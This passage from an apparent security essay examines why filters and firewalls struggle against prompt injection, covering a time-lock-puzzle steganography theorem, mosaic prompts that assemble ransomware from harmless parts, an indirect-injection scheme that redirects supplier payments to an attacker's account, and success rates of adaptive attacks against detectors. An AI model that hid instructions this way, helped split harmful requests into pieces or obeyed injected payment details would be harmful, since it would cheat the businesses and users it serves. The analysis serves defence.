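1. Start with any source of harmless prompts that has enough variety. A language model that writes such prompts chooses many of its words partly at random.
2. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle.
3. The attacker uses the puzzle to make the random choices of words. For example, a 0 might produce "big" and a 1 "large". The result reads like any other harmless prompt.
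4. A specially built model recovers the puzzle from the choice of words, spends the time needed to solve it, and follows the instruction inside.
5. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time. It therefore can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, and since it has to accept harmless prompts, it lets the attack through.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals while it is in use.

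Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it. Developers can mark a model's output with a watermark, a hidden pattern in its choice of words. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, so can a hidden instruction. A check that reduces a bill to four short values is a far more drastic edit, and a watermark seems unlikely to survive it.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that any model in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that attackers have exploited apparently contrived flaws before, as in 2016, when an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

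The specially built model is the biggest difference between Ball and colleagues' setup and the one an ordinary firewall faces. They treat the model as untrusted, while the usual threat model for injection assumes that nobody has tampered with it. An ordinary agent would first need to be told to look for a puzzle in the wording. In Graves' tests, models seldom decoded hidden messages unless the prompt explained the encoding, and a filter could look for that explanation.

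An operator can also use a filter as slow as the agent's model, such as the same model acting as judge, and the theorem would not apply. Ball and colleagues object that anybody with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection is weaker here, because the operator already trusts the model and only wants it to look at the text separately from the task.

### Harmful results from harmless parts

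In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues make a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on cryptography. Suppose a user wants a model to produce something forbidden, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its parts, such as file encryption, also have ordinary uses. The user asks for each part in a separate conversation and then assembles them. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks answers one at a time has nothing to block. Glukhov and colleagues call this attack a mosaic prompt.

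They also prove a result about filters on a model's output:

1. Assume that the model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
2. A harmful text is still harmful in code if the user can decode it.
3. The filter doesn't know which code the user has chosen, so any innocent-looking output might be a harmful text in disguise.
4. The filter must therefore either block everything or allow everything.

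Glukhov and colleagues say that this proof covers only outputs. A content firewall checks the model's inputs, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. For inputs that contain programs, they cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine what every program will do. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but checking programs is still hard in practice.

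The mosaic argument is more relevant to firewalls, but in Glukhov and colleagues' example the user knows how the parts fit together, whereas with indirect injection the agent has to combine them. The parts must therefore fit together naturally, or some text must explain how to combine them. Suppose one email says that a supplier now publishes its payment details on its website, and the website gives the attacker's account number. A firewall that checks the email and the page separately might pass both, because each contains ordinary business information, and the agent could then use the attacker's account number when paying a bill.

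This is a reason to check the final payment as well as each document. The argument concerns what a knowledgeable attacker could do in the worst case, so it doesn't prove that filters fail often. Many attackers put the whole command in one place, where an ordinary filter can find it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

### Does it help to raise the attacker's costs?

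A filter can be useful even if some attacks get through. If it makes an attack slow and expensive, many attackers will give up or choose another target. This is a reasonable argument for filtering, but it holds only if the filter adds enough time and expense to deter them.

Adapting the attack took little extra effort in AutoDojo's tests. Against PIGuard, the attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so the attacker gained most of the benefit in the first two rounds. Each round takes more than one run of the agent, because AutoDojo tries each text on several user tasks, and the starting texts need testing too. But the whole search needs only a handful of new texts. When Ma and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the rate after six rounds was 26.2%, so the attacker didn't need Gemini.

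Keeping the detector's scores secret didn't help. When AutoDojo received PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, apparently because its texts became more focused on getting past the filter and less persuasive to the agent.

BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each task where the attacker never succeeded as 64. That is an increase of about 75%, but only about seven more attempts. If an attempt costs a few pence in model fees, the increase wouldn't deter anybody who hoped to redirect a company's payment. The attacker can also reuse a successful text on other victims, which lowers the cost per victim.

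Retraining the detector on the successful texts would help against attackers who copy them, but Ma and colleagues point out that an adaptive attacker would run the search again on the retrained detector. They have published AutoDojo's code and a library of texts it has already optimised so that others can test defences, but this also makes an attacker's work easier.

The case for a filter is stronger against attackers who don't adapt. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web reuse a few dozen templates, and a filter can stop many of these without inconveniencing users much. The case is also stronger when the model itself is hard to fool, so before adding a filter, an operator might compare that with changing the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks that changed files, messages or other data succeeded on 66.67% of tasks against Flash-Lite with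 the detector, and on 7.90% against Claude Sonnet 5 without one.

The researchers could reset their agents after every failure, but somebody who emails an accounts department may get only a few attempts before a person becomes suspicious. Each failure can also leave an alarm in the firewall's log. A single alarm is weak evidence of an attack because most alarms are false, but several for one sender in a week are worth investigating. The operator could then hold that sender's messages for review.

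This advantage disappears if the attacker can buy the same agent with the same firewall. They can then test attacks on their own account until one works, so the victim's firewall receives only the working version.
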